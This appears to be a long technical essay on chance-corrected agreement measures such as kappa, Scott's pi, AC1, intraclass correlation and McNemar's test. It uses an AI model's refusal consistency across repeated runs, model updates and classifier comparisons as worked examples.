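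Westover, Westover and Westover (2024), in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, simplify the account of guessing. They assume that raters always get easy cases right and that each rater tosses a fair coin on hard ones. Only hard cases can produce mismatches, and on average half of them do, so the best estimate of the number of hard cases is twice the number of mismatches.

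If each run decides hard requests by a fair coin flip, two runs should differ on half of them, so the 40 requests on which the assistant's runs differ imply 80 hard ones. The other 40 match by chance, with 20 refused by both runs and 20 answered by both. If the assistant also always refuses 10 requests and always answers the remaining 910, the table has its original counts of 30 requests refused by both runs, 930 answered by both, and 20 for each kind of disagreement. Excluding the 40 chance matches leaves 960 requests, and the assistant always gives the same response to 920 of them, or 0.958. AC1 estimates this proportion, and its value here is 0.956.

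The kappa of 0.58 is consistent with this. On average, 40 of the 50 requests that the assistant refuses in each run are ones it refuses only half the time. An evaluator can reasonably report the raw agreement of 0.96 to show how often the assistant has a settled response, but that figure would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether its refusals are settled.

Gwet's approximation fits the assistant less well than the final score suggests. An assistant that tossed a fair coin on 19% of requests would refuse at least 95 per run on average, and this one refuses 50. The error has little effect on the score here because both estimates of chance agreement are small, but it matters more when the labels are balanced. If an assistant refused half of all requests and its runs matched on 96%, Gwet's formula would treat every request as a guess and give an AC1 of 0.92, while the easy-and-hard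 version would give 0.958. Westover and colleagues show that Gwet's formula is biased at intermediate levels of agreement. The bias also depends on how the easy cases divide between the labels, as these two assistants show, although Westover and colleagues conclude that it doesn't.

### Five scores for two pairs of runs

The die-rolling assistant, whose unrelated runs match on 90.5% of requests on average, is a direct test of all five baselines.

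| Measure | How the imagined runs choose labels | Chance agreement at 5% refusals | Real assistant (raw agreement 0.96) | Die-rolling assistant (raw agreement 0.905) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, or PABAK | All labels equally often | 0.500 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa | At the pooled rates | 0.905 | 0.5789 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | At each run's own rates | 0.905 | 0.5789 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | From the pool, without replacement | 0.90495 | 0.5792 | 0.0005 |
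| AC1 | By guessing on some items only | 0.095 | 0.956 | 0.895 |

Kappa gives unrelated runs an average of zero whatever their label rates. Pi and alpha also average zero, apart from tiny sample-size effects like the 0.0005, when the runs have the same underlying rates, as two runs of one model under the same settings should. S and AC1 average zero only when the two labels are equally common. For unrelated runs that each refuse a fraction p of requests, S is (1 − 2p)², and AC1 is S divided by the raw agreement. As refusals become rarer, both scores approach 1 even for an assistant that refuses at random. At a refusal rate of 1%, S is 0.96 and AC1 is 0.98.

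The die-rolling assistant also shows where the guessing assumption fails. Its runs differ on 95 requests, which under fair-coin guessing would imply 190 hard requests and at least 47 shared refusals, but they share two or three. Apart from sampling noise, fair-coin guessing should produce at least as many shared refusals as refusals unique to either run, so an evaluator can check the table for this before trusting AC1. The real assistant passes, with 30 shared refusals and 20 unshared in each run.

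S and AC1 still measure how rarely a label changes between runs. When the number of labels is the same, S ranks pairs of runs exactly as raw agreement does, and AC1 usually gives a similar ranking. The schoolchildren who answered the smoking question twice have a kappa of 0.80, well above the assistant's 0.58. But their S of 0.83 and AC1 of about 0.85 are both below the assistant's, because their answers changed more often.

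The measures also differ when neither run refuses anything. S and AC1 are then 1, and the other three are undefined. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning from the statisticians Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model rather than repairing the same measure. That is the right way to read the table, whichever side one takes in the long dispute over which is better.

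### A baseline set by the test format

A fixed baseline of 1/k is correct whenever one side of the comparison uses all k labels equally often, because chance agreement is then Σpⱼ × 1/k = 1/k, whatever the other side's rates pⱼ are. On an exam whose correct answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a model that always picks B gets 25%, the same as random guessing. Subtracting 1/4 therefore removes the benefit of favoring any letter, but it wouldn't if the correct answer were usually B.

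Both situations occur in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which examines whether a model agrees with itself across two roles. In each test, a model writes something with a given property, and then the same model, in a new prompt, has to respond in a way that fits the property. For example, it writes a valid example of a concept and then judges whether the text is one. The study ran 12 such tests on ten models, covering 491 concepts in 3,951 trials. A is the share of trials in which the two roles agree, and E depends only on the format of the test. E is 1/5 for the multiple-choice test with five options, 1/4 for the one with four, and 1/2 for the ten tests that end in a yes or no.

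Correcting for chance makes tests with different formats comparable. In the four-option test, the model rewrites a question so that the option before the original answer becomes correct, and then solves it. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the intended option 44% of the time. In one of the yes/no tests, models give a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judge whether the reasoning is incomplete. On average they said yes 46% of the time. These raw figures are close, but the corrected scores are 0.26 and −0.08. The baseline for the four-option test is a random guess among the options. This is the right baseline as long as the intended answers are spread evenly over the letters, because then a model gains nothing by favoring one letter.

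In the yes/no tests, the expected answer is always "yes", even when the model has to write something flawed, because the follow-up question is then whether the text is an *invalid* example or has *wrong* reasoning. A model that always answered "yes" would score a perfect 1 on all ten tests, and one that answered "yes" 90% of the time without reading would score 0.80. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge this problem, which they call endorsement bias, and write that separating it from consistency needs more work.

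Kappa would not solve this, because one side of the comparison has only one label. Chance agreement therefore equals raw agreement, and any model that ever said no would get a kappa of exactly zero. The design has to change instead. If the evaluator asked the same question ("Is this a valid example?") about equal numbers of valid and invalid examples, half of the expected answers would be "no", and a baseline of 1/2 would be correct however often the model tends to say yes.

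The published scores allow a rough version of this check. Mistral Large accepted about 82% of its valid examples as valid but only 28% of its deliberately invalid ones as invalid, for corrected scores of 0.64 and −0.44. If rejecting "invalid" means accepting "valid", it treated 82% of the first group and 72% of the second as valid, so it hardly told them apart. It may have judged leniently, or it may have been poor at writing invalid examples. The average of the two scores, 0.10, is a much better summary than 0.64 alone. Averaging cancels a bias towards "valid" but not one towards "yes", which is the expected answer in both tests.

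The choice of baseline matters for the paper's main finding, that models with higher self-consistency reproduce more of the medical mistakes that clinicians had flagged in earlier AI answers. The link is between models, since the regression coefficient falls from 1.116 to 0.147 (standard error 0.334) when the analysis compares each model only with itself. A tendency to answer yes would also be a trait of the whole model. Subtracting 1/2 from every model's self-consistency on a yes/no test doesn't change their order, so some of the models that look consistent may only be prone to answering yes.

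Mancoridis and Hitzig also repeated 200 of the trials five times each. On average, 92.3% of the runs gave the trial's most common outcome, a figure they don't correct for chance. Even with a fair coin, an average of 69% of five tosses match the majority. In these trials, the two roles agreed in about 80% of the runs, and five unrelated runs with that rate would match their majority about 81% of the time. With that baseline, the usual formula reduces 0.923 to about 0.59. This may still be too high, because the calculation pools all 200 trials. Agreement rates differed a lot between tests, and calculating chance separately for each test would give a somewhat higher baseline.

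## What the score measures when one model is sampled repeatedly

The score of 0.58 describes two particular runs. To infer anything from it about the assistant itself, or about later runs, we need a statistical model of how the answers arise. The simplest model gives each request its own *response probability*, the chance that the assistant refuses that request in a single sample.

### A probability for every request

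The response probability of request i, written pᵢ, is the chance that the assistant refuses it. An assistant that always refuses to explain how to build a bomb has a pᵢ of 1 for that request, and one that always answers a question about sourdough has a pᵢ of 0. A request to write a villain's threatening letter might fall in between. In each run the assistant draws one answer per request, and the draws are independent given pᵢ, so if you already knew pᵢ, seeing the first run's answer wouldn't help you predict the second's.

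Kraemer (1979), writing about medical diagnosis in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, objected that statisticians defined kappa only by the procedure for computing it, and proposed a definition in terms of a population of patients. Each patient has a "risk", which is the proportion of all possible observations of that patient that would be positive. This population model suits repeated runs of a language model better than repeated diagnoses by a doctor in one respect, because a doctor may remember the patient, while a language model normally starts each run afresh.

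The response probability depends on the whole setup, including the prompt wording, the temperature and the grader that turns replies into labels. Larsen recorded 81 label changes for Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature zero, and the judge model alone caused at least nine of them. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that stored answers on a provider's servers, or changes in the service during the experiment, would violate the assumption that runs are independent.

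### From response probabilities to the score

For a single request, two independent runs match, as before, with probability

pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)² = 1 − 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all the requests. Expected raw agreement is then

A = 1 − 2W

Both runs refuse at the same expected rate p̄, the average of the pᵢ, so chance agreement is

E = 1 − 2p̄(1 − p̄)

Subtracting gives A − E = 2[p̄(1 − p̄) − W]. Since W is the mean of pᵢ minus the mean of pᵢ², the bracket equals

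p̄ − p̄² − p̄ + mean(pᵢ²) = mean(pᵢ²) − p̄²

which is the variance of the response probabilities, Var(pᵢ). Dividing by 1 − E = 2p̄(1 − p̄) cancels the twos:

score = Var(pᵢ) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

The denominator is the variance of a single answer, coded 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, to a request picked at random. The derivation shows that it equals Var(pᵢ) + W. Var(pᵢ) is the variance that arises because the assistant treats different requests differently, and W is the variance that remains when someone repeats the same request. The corrected score is therefore the share of the variance in answers that is due to the request.

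The score can also be defined by how often the assistant's answers match. A is the probability that two runs give matching answers to the same request, and E is the probability that the answers to two requests picked at random match. The score is the difference, A − E, as a fraction of its largest possible value, 1 − E.

A variance can't be negative, so under this sampling model the true score lies between 0 and 1. Two runs may still score slightly below zero by chance, but a clearly negative score would mean the runs were not sampled independently.

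### Three assistants that refuse 5% of requests

Suppose three assistants each refuse 5% of the same 1,000 requests on average. The first always refuses the same 50 and never refuses the others. The second refuses each of 100 requests half the time and never refuses the other 900. The third is the die-rolling assistant, which refuses each request with probability 0.05.

For the second assistant, W is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so raw agreement is 0.95. The variance of its response probabilities is 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0225, and dividing this by 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.47.

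| Assistant | Raw agreement | Corrected score | Chance of refusing again after a refusal | Requests with mixed answers over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses the same 50 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 100% | 0 |
| Refuses 100 half the time | 0.950 | 0.47 | 50% | 94 |
| Refuses any request 5% of the time | 0.905 | 0.00 | 5% | 226 |

Raw agreement is above 0.9 for all three assistants, although the first has a fixed policy and the third has none. The score S, which assumes that both answers are equally likely by chance, equals 1 − 4W under this model, which gives 1, 0.90 and 0.81 respectively.

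The share of requests that get mixed answers can also mislead, because it doesn't show how the variation is spread across requests. Larsen found that, depending on the model, 5% to 12% of harmful requests got mixed labels across five seeds at temperature 0, and 12% to 24% did at temperature 1. A rate near 23% could come from a model that is equally likely to give either answer on a quarter of the requests and is consistent on the rest, or from one that gives the less common answer 5% of the time on every request. Larsen's plot of individual requests favors the first kind of explanation, since the models consistently refuse most requests and vary on a smaller group.

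### What one answer predicts about the next

In Kraemer's more practical interpretation, the score is the chance that a fresh run will refuse a request the assistant has just refused, minus the chance that it will refuse one the assistant has just answered. Requests with a high pᵢ are overrepresented among refusals, in proportion to pᵢ, so the first chance is mean(pᵢ²)/p̄, which equals p̄ + score × (1 − p̄). The second chance is p̄ − score × p̄.

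In the original table of two runs, the assistant refused 50 requests in the first run and refused 30 of them (60%) again in the second. Of the 950 it answered in the first run, it refused 20 (2.1%) in the second. The difference between these rates is 57.9 percentage points, which matches the kappa of 0.579. A user deciding whether to retry after a refusal learns more from the 60% than from the raw agreement of 0.96.

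Kraemer's interpretation doesn't require any particular distribution of the pᵢ, and two runs aren't enough to identify the distribution. The assistant's table fits the mixture in the previous section, with 10 requests that it always refuses and 80 that it refuses half the time. The table fits equally well with about 83 requests that the assistant refuses 60% of the time. Both distributions have a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.0275. Over ten runs, an assistant with the first distribution would refuse at least 10 of the requests in every run, while one with the second would usually refuse none or one in every run.

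### More than two labels

With several labels, each request has a probability pᵢⱼ for every label j. Two runs match on request i with probability Σpᵢⱼ², and chance agreement is Σp̄ⱼ², where p̄ⱼ is the overall rate of label j. The same subtraction then gives

score = ΣVar(pᵢⱼ) / Σp̄ⱼ(1 − p̄ⱼ)

Kraemer points out that the overall score is a weighted average of the separate scores for each label, with p̄ⱼ(1 − p̄ⱼ) as the weights. Suppose an assistant always refuses 50 of 1,000 requests, always fully answers 850, and on the other 100 is equally likely to answer fully or comply partially. The score is 1 for refusals, 0.47 for partial compliance and 0.72 for full answers. The overall score is 0.135/0.185 = 0.73, which doesn't show that the assistant refuses the same 50 requests every time.

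The same replies would score 1 if the evaluator counted partial compliance as an answer and 0.72 if the evaluator counted it as a refusal. The choice of labels can also lose information. Kraemer considers a continuous, normally distributed measurement with a reliability of 0.70, such as blood pressure, that doctors reduce to "high" or "not high". Even with the cutoff at the median, where the loss is smallest, the score falls to 0.49. An evaluator who turns a model's numerical grades into pass or fail should expect a similar loss.

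### Reliability and the intraclass correlation

*Reliability* is an older idea than kappa. It comes from classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) explains that the theory splits an observed score into a true score and an error, and defines reliability as the squared correlation between the observed and true scores.

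For a model sampled repeatedly, the natural true score is pᵢ, and the observed score is a single 0 or 1. The covariance between them is Var(pᵢ), because the sampling error averages out to zero for each request. The squared correlation is therefore

Var(pᵢ)² / [Var(pᵢ) × p̄(1 − p̄)] = Var(pᵢ) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

The corrected score is therefore the reliability of a single answer as a measure of the request's response probability. Statisticians call such a share of variance an *intraclass correlation* and usually estimate it with a one-way analysis of variance, which compares variation between items with variation within them.

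The two traditions give nearly the same numbers. *Large sample variance of kappa* (Fleiss, Nee and Landis, 1979) showed that kappa for many raters equals the intraclass correlation apart from terms that vanish as the number of subjects grows. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the version for two interchangeable ratings is algebraically the same as Scott's pi. *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* (Blackman and Koval, 1993) showed that Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa and two other estimators are equivalent in large samples under Kraemer's model.

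The textbook picture only partly applies to labels. A bathroom scale may have the same error for everyone, but the sampling error in a label is zero when pᵢ is 0 or 1 and largest when pᵢ is one half. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) collected 100 repeated verdicts from each judge model on which of five responses was best, and applied a classical reliability coefficient, McDonald's omega. They assumed that the error in a verdict is independent of the true judgment, which is hard to defend for labels because a judge that always picks the same response makes no sampling error, while one that often switches between two responses makes a lot.

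"Reliability" also has another meaning in AI evaluation. Stanford's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, defines it as the share of score variance that comes from differences between the models on a benchmark. Differences between items count as noise under that definition because the aim is to rank models, but they are the signal when measuring whether one model gives consistent answers across runs. A reported reliability of 0.9 could refer to either quantity, so the reader has to check which variance is in the numerator.

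### Averaging several runs

If one answer is an unreliable measure of pᵢ, the evaluator can sample the request K times and record the fraction of refusals. Averaging K independent draws divides the sampling variance by K and leaves the differences between requests alone, so the reliability of the fraction is

Var(pᵢ) / (Var(pᵢ) + W/K)

If r is the reliability of a single run, this equals Kr / [1 + (K − 1)r], the *Spearman–Brown formula* of 1910. For the assistant that refuses 100 requests half the time, reliability rises from 0.47 with one run to 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.005) = 0.82 with five runs and 0.90 with ten. The real assistant's reliability rises from 0.58 with one run to 0.87 with five. The formula is exact for the simple ratio of variances used here. Kraemer showed that it also holds approximately for kappa after a transformation that evens out the sampling error.

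The figure of 0.82 is the expected correlation between the fractions of refusals in one set of five runs and those in another. Using the majority label instead of the fraction can lose the gain. If the assistant refuses a request half the time, the majority of five answers is also a refusal half the time, so two majority votes would match no more often than two single answers and the score would stay at 0.47. Majority voting does help when the model leans one way. If it refuses a request 80% of the time, the majority of five answers will be a refusal 94% of the time.

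Majority voting would also make the die-rolling assistant look much more consistent. Only about one majority vote in 860 would refuse a given request, so two majority votes would match on 99.8% of requests. The corrected score would still be zero, because the assistant is equally likely to refuse every request.

Averaging repeated runs gives a more precise estimate of pᵢ but doesn't correct the model's errors. A judge that accepts a particular wrong answer 95% of the time will accept it in nearly every run. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models each judge ten times per item whether a response matched a reference answer. On the balanced half of their data, they computed the intraclass correlation separately for items with correct and incorrect responses. Within each group every item deserves the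 same verdict, so items differ only in how often the judge errs. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. At those levels, ten verdicts on one item carry as much information about the judge's error rates as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

The same arithmetic limits how much repeated runs can improve the precision of a benchmark average. Zhou and colleagues show that when the goal is to estimate a model's pass rate on new problems of the same kind, even unlimited repetition can't reduce the variance of the estimate below the intraclass correlation times the single-run variance. At the median correlation in their data, 0.74, repetition would narrow confidence intervals by about 14% at most, and adding new problems narrows them more.

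### The score depends on the items as well as the model

The assistant that refuses 100 of 1,000 requests half the time, and never refuses the rest, scores 0.47. If we add 100 requests so clearly dangerous that it always refuses them, its score rises to 0.81, even though its behavior on the original requests hasn't changed. Raw agreement rises only from 0.950 to 0.955.

Any clear-cut item raises the score, because it adds nothing to the total sampling variation, Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), but increases the total variance that the evaluator divides by. The size of the increase depends on the kind of item. Adding more harmless requests, which this assistant always answers, can never lift its score above 0.50, because a refused request would still have only a 50% chance of being refused again. An evaluator who kept only the 100 borderline requests would get a score of zero, because they all have the same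 response probability.

Kraemer gives a medical example in which only the proportion of sick patients changes. A test is right 95% of the time for both sick and healthy patients. Its score is 0.45 if 5% of patients are sick and 0.81 if half are. Raw agreement between two runs of the test is 0.905 in both populations, because each patient's result is equally uncertain. Kraemer adds that few diagnostic procedures are more accurate than this, so 0.45 may be close to the best achievable when 5% of patients are sick.

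Zhou and colleagues' data contain a similar pair. They ran 16 models five times each, mostly at a temperature of 0.3, on 99 recent programming problems, and counted a run as a pass if LeetCode accepted the code. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same sampling variation (W was 0.039 and 0.042), which implies raw agreement of about 0.92 for both. Yet their intraclass correlations were 0.66 and 0.83. Gemini passed 87% of the time, so its pass rate varied little between problems, whereas Claude passed 53% of the time and the problems split much more evenly into ones it could solve and ones it couldn't. Gemini's lower score therefore doesn't show that its results varied more from run to run.

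Qwen-Turbo had the highest correlation, 0.95, but passed only 35% of the time. On average, the models passed about 80% of the problems in either all five runs or none, so scores were generally high. Zhou and colleagues caution that a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty, or a different temperature, would give different values. Scores are therefore comparable across models only when the models share the same items and settings, and even then differences in pass rates can change the scores.

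A deterministic model scores 1 however wrong its answers are, as long as it doesn't give every item the same label. Zhang and Martinez's smallest judge, Gemma 3 1B, accepted 88% of the correct responses and 79% of the incorrect ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. Yet its intraclass correlation of 0.89 was the highest of the seven judges under the standard prompt. Fixing the random seed can also produce a score of 1. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty argue that the answer is then still a single draw from the model's distribution, and repeating it gives no information about what another seed would have produced.

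The score is still undefined for a model that gives the same answer to every request on every run, and Kraemer's definition explicitly excludes this case. A single request can determine whether the score is defined. For example, an assistant that always refuses one request out of 1,000 and always answers the rest has a score of 1, but its score becomes undefined if the evaluator drops that request.

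## When the two runs use the labels at different rates

In the original table, both runs refused 50 of the 1,000 requests. Suppose the developer then updates the assistant, and the new version refuses 150 of the same requests:

| | New version: refuse | New version: answer | Old version, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version: refuse** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Old version: answer** | 110 | 840 | 950 |
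| **New version, total** | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The labels match on 880 requests, a raw agreement of 0.88. Unrelated runs with these refusal rates would match on 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.815 of requests, so kappa is 0.065/0.185 = 0.351. Two runs of the old version had a kappa of 0.58, so the update seems to have changed which requests the assistant refuses. But kappa is lower both because the new version refuses more often and because it answers 10 requests that the old version refused.

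### Two meanings of "bias"

Both versions answer most requests, so the two runs share a lean toward one label. They also refuse at different rates, 5% and 15%. People call both the lean and the difference in rates "bias". An evaluator who calls a model judge biased usually means that it leans toward some answers, such as whichever comes first, possibly in every run. In the statistics of agreement, "bias" means the difference in rates between the two runs.

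*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes an index for each. The prevalence index is (*a* − *d*)/*n*, which is (40 − 840)/1,000 = −0.80 here, and the bias index is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, which is (10 − 110)/1,000 = −0.10. If p and q are the two refusal rates, the prevalence index equals p + q − 1 and the bias index equals p − q. With two labels, chance agreement depends only on these two numbers:

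E for kappa = (1 + prevalence² − bias²) / 2

E for Scott's pi = (1 + prevalence²) / 2

Chance agreement is 0.815 for kappa and 0.82 for pi. When both runs favor the same label, chance agreement rises under both definitions, so both statistics correct for the extra matches. If the average rates stay fixed, a difference between the runs' rates lowers kappa's chance agreement but not pi's, so pi is slightly lower than kappa, at 0.06/0.18 = 0.333.

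The meaning of a rate difference depends on what changed between the runs. If the model, prompt and settings stayed the same, both runs have the same expected refusal rate, and any gap is sampling noise. Each mismatch is then equally likely to have its refusal in either run, so the gap between the two refusal totals has a standard deviation of √(*b* + *c*), where *b* + *c* is the number of mismatches. With 40 mismatches that is about 6, so a gap between 50 refusals in one run and 56 in the next is a typical amount of noise.

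After an update, a new prompt or a switch to another model, a difference in rates may be real. The two versions differ on 120 requests. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the gap would typically be about 11 refusals, but it is 100. If two runs of a supposedly unchanged model differed this much, the evaluator should suspect that the provider had changed the model or that the grader had changed.

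### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published a test based on this comparison in 1947. It squares the gap and divides by the number of mismatches:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the two rates are really equal, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time and 10.8 about once in a thousand times. For the two versions it is 100²/120 = 83.3. The formula leaves out the matches because a request that both versions refuse adds one to each total and doesn't change the gap.

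The test therefore doesn't measure how well the runs agree. Two runs that each refuse 50 requests, but refuse none of the same ones, get a value of 0, the best possible result. The value also grows with the number of items: a table with the same proportions as the update but only 100 requests gives 8.3. With enough items, even a tiny rate difference will be statistically significant, so the evaluator should report its size too.

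### The highest kappa that the rates allow

When one version refuses 50 of 1,000 requests and the other refuses 150, at least 100 labels must differ, so raw agreement can't exceed 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.815, so kappa can't exceed (0.90 − 0.815)/0.185 = 0.459. A new version that refused everything the old one refused, plus 100 other requests, would score 0.459 even though it never reversed a refusal. With more than two labels, the highest possible raw agreement is found by taking the smaller of the two runs' rates for each label and adding them up.

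Dividing 0.351 by 0.459 gives 0.76. Chance would produce 7.5 shared refusals, the refusal rates allow at most 50, and the versions share 40, which is 76% of the way from 7.5 to 50. This ratio is useful for checking whether the new version kept the old refusals. It is misleading on its own, because the version that added 100 refusals and reversed none would score 1. The evaluator should therefore report it with both refusal rates.

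Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, separate the two kinds of change differently. They imagine that one set of labels copies the other with a fixed probability and otherwise draws at random from rates of its own. If Pⱼ are the label rates of the run being copied and Qⱼ those of the other, then

kappa = copying probability × (1 − ΣPⱼ²) / (1 − ΣPⱼQⱼ)

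When the rates are equal, the fraction is 1 and kappa equals the copying probability. For the update, with the new version copying the old one, the fraction is 0.095/0.185 = 0.51 and the copying probability is 0.68. With two labels, the copying probability is the difference between the new version's refusal rate on requests the old one refused and its rate on requests the old one answered. Here those rates are 80% and 11.6%, a difference of 68.4 percentage points.

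The result depends on which version is the reference. The old version refused 26.7% of the requests that the new one refuses and 1.2% of those it answers, so the copying probability in that direction is 0.25. Kappa, at 0.351, falls between the copying probabilities for the two directions. A developer who wants to know whether old refusals survived the update needs the first direction, which shows that the new version still refuses 80% of them. One who wants to know how many current refusals are new needs the second, which shows that 26.7% are old and the rest are new.

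### How a rate difference can raise kappa

A larger rate difference can also make kappa higher when raw agreement is the same. This is the second of two "paradoxes" that the physician Alvan Feinstein and the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti described in 1990 (the first is that kappa can be low when raw agreement is high). In two tables that *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* examines, two raters agree on 60 of 100 cases:

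| Both yes | First only | Second only | Both no | Rates of "yes" | Kappa | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% and 70% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% and 30% | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The raters in the second table differ much more in how often they say "yes", yet their kappa is twice as high. Their matches are also more evenly divided between "yes" and "no", which lowers chance agreement under both definitions, so pi rises too.

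Two other tables from the same paper differ only in how the mismatches split, and so in how far apart the two raters' rates of "yes" are. In each table, the raters agree on "yes" in 40 cases and on "no" in 20, and they disagree in 40. When the mismatches split 20 and 20, kappa is 0.17. When they split 35 and 5, kappa is 0.24. Pi is 0.17 both times. The same thing happens with the assistant's update. If its 120 mismatches had split 60 and 60, both versions would have refused 10% of requests, and kappa and pi would both have been 0.333. Because 110 of the mismatches go one way, kappa is 0.351, while pi stays at 0.333.

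Kappa takes the two rates as given. Runs with different rates match less often by chance, so the same raw agreement is a larger improvement on chance. The best argument for this approach is that unrelated runs should score zero. Two unrelated runs that refuse 5% and 15% of requests have an expected kappa of zero but a pi of about −0.03, and at rates of 20% and 80%, pi would be −0.36. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer 20% and 80% of questions correctly, and are both right or both wrong on half of them. Unrelated models with those accuracies would match on only 32% of questions, so the two models in the example have a kappa of 0.26. Their pi is 0, the same as for two models that are each right half the time and match on half the questions.

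The case for pi is that some raters are supposed to be interchangeable. If a company wants to replace one version of its assistant with another without users noticing, 110 new refusals are as disruptive as 60 new refusals and 60 reversed ones, so a score that improves when all the mismatches go one way is misleading. Goel and colleagues accept that pi's assumption makes sense for judging the reliability of surveys, or how closely a model judge matches human judges.

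For two runs of an unchanged model, the choice of chance term hardly matters. With 50 refusals in one run and 56 in the other, the two terms differ by less than 0.00002. After a model update, kappa seems better to me only if it is reported with both refusal rates, because it doesn't fully count the difference between them.

### Two classifiers of the same reasoning

The main result of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) is a difference in how often classifiers apply the same label. Young gave 12 open-weight models questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and kept the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to that answer. Classifiers then labeled the model's written reasoning "faithful" if it acknowledged the hint's role. One classifier was a pipeline that searched for telltale phrases and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language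 models. Another was a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.

The pipeline called 82.6% of the cases faithful and Sonnet 69.7%. Their verdicts matched on 73.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.28. The results varied a lot with the type of hint:

| Type of hint | Both faithful | Pipeline only | Sonnet only | Both unfaithful | Raw agreement | Kappa | McNemar's χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 56.5% | 0.06 | 877.0 |
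| Grader | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 80.8% | 0.42 | 12.7 |

A sycophancy hint presents the wrong answer as someone's opinion, such as a professor's. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The pipeline counts that as faithful because the reasoning mentions the hint, while Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because the reasoning doesn't give the hint as a reason for the answer. Young argues that the two classifiers measure different things, mention and dependence, and that neither is simply wrong. There were no human labels to settle the matter.

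The pipeline called 97.3% of cases faithful and Sonnet called 53.9% faithful. Those rates allow a kappa of at most 0.064, so the observed 0.06 is close to the maximum, even though it looks like near-total disagreement about individual cases. Of the 56 cases that the pipeline called unfaithful, Sonnet also rejected 54, compared with about 26 expected by chance. Pi for the same table is −0.18 because it counts all 883 one-sided mismatches in full. Sonnet mostly applies a stricter standard, which neither kappa nor pi shows on its own.

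The grader hints show nearly the reverse pattern. The classifiers' rates are close, at 80.6% and 77.7%, and would allow a kappa as high as 0.91, but the actual kappa is only 0.42 because the 543 mismatches go in both directions. McNemar's test is significant here as well (p < 0.001), but with 2,829 cases even a small difference in rates can be significant. An evaluator could reconcile the two classifiers on sycophancy by agreeing on a definition, but that would probably help less with the grader hints. For those, an evaluator could first measure each classifier's self-agreement to see how much of the disagreement is noise.

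The rate difference also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. Young recommends reporting the range of results from several classifiers instead of a single faithfulness rate.

### Error consistency between two models

Two different models usually differ in accuracy, so a rate difference is normal when comparing their mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called *error consistency*, which is kappa calculated on the labels "right" and "wrong". If the two accuracies are p and q, chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). They used the measure to compare 16 image-recognition networks with people who sorted the same altered pictures into 16 categories. In one test, each picture had the shape of one object and the surface texture of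 another. Pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331. The standard network ResNet-50 averaged 0.068 with people, and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, averaged 0.066. The two networks scored 0.711 with each other. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks and people were probably using very different strategies, and that CORnet-S behaved like an ordinary network despite its design. Low error consistency is better evidence of different strategies than high error consistency is of a shared one, because two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

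Klein and colleagues show that error consistency is only partly disentangled from accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Klein paper, describe it as disentangled. If one system is always right, error consistency is 0 whatever the other does, and a difference in accuracy caps the score just as a difference in refusal rates does. On black silhouettes, people in the 2020 study were right 75% of the time on average and the networks 54%. A person and a network with those accuracies can't score above 0.56, while two people who are each right 75% of the time can reach 1.

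Klein and colleagues also reanalyzed a later comparison of 52 networks with people. The gap between networks and people remained, but the uncertainty was too large to distinguish any network from those ranked next to it. To make the score easier to interpret, they suggest choosing test items that the reference group, here people, gets right half the time. The fraction in their formula is then 1, and kappa equals the copying probability whatever the other system's accuracy.

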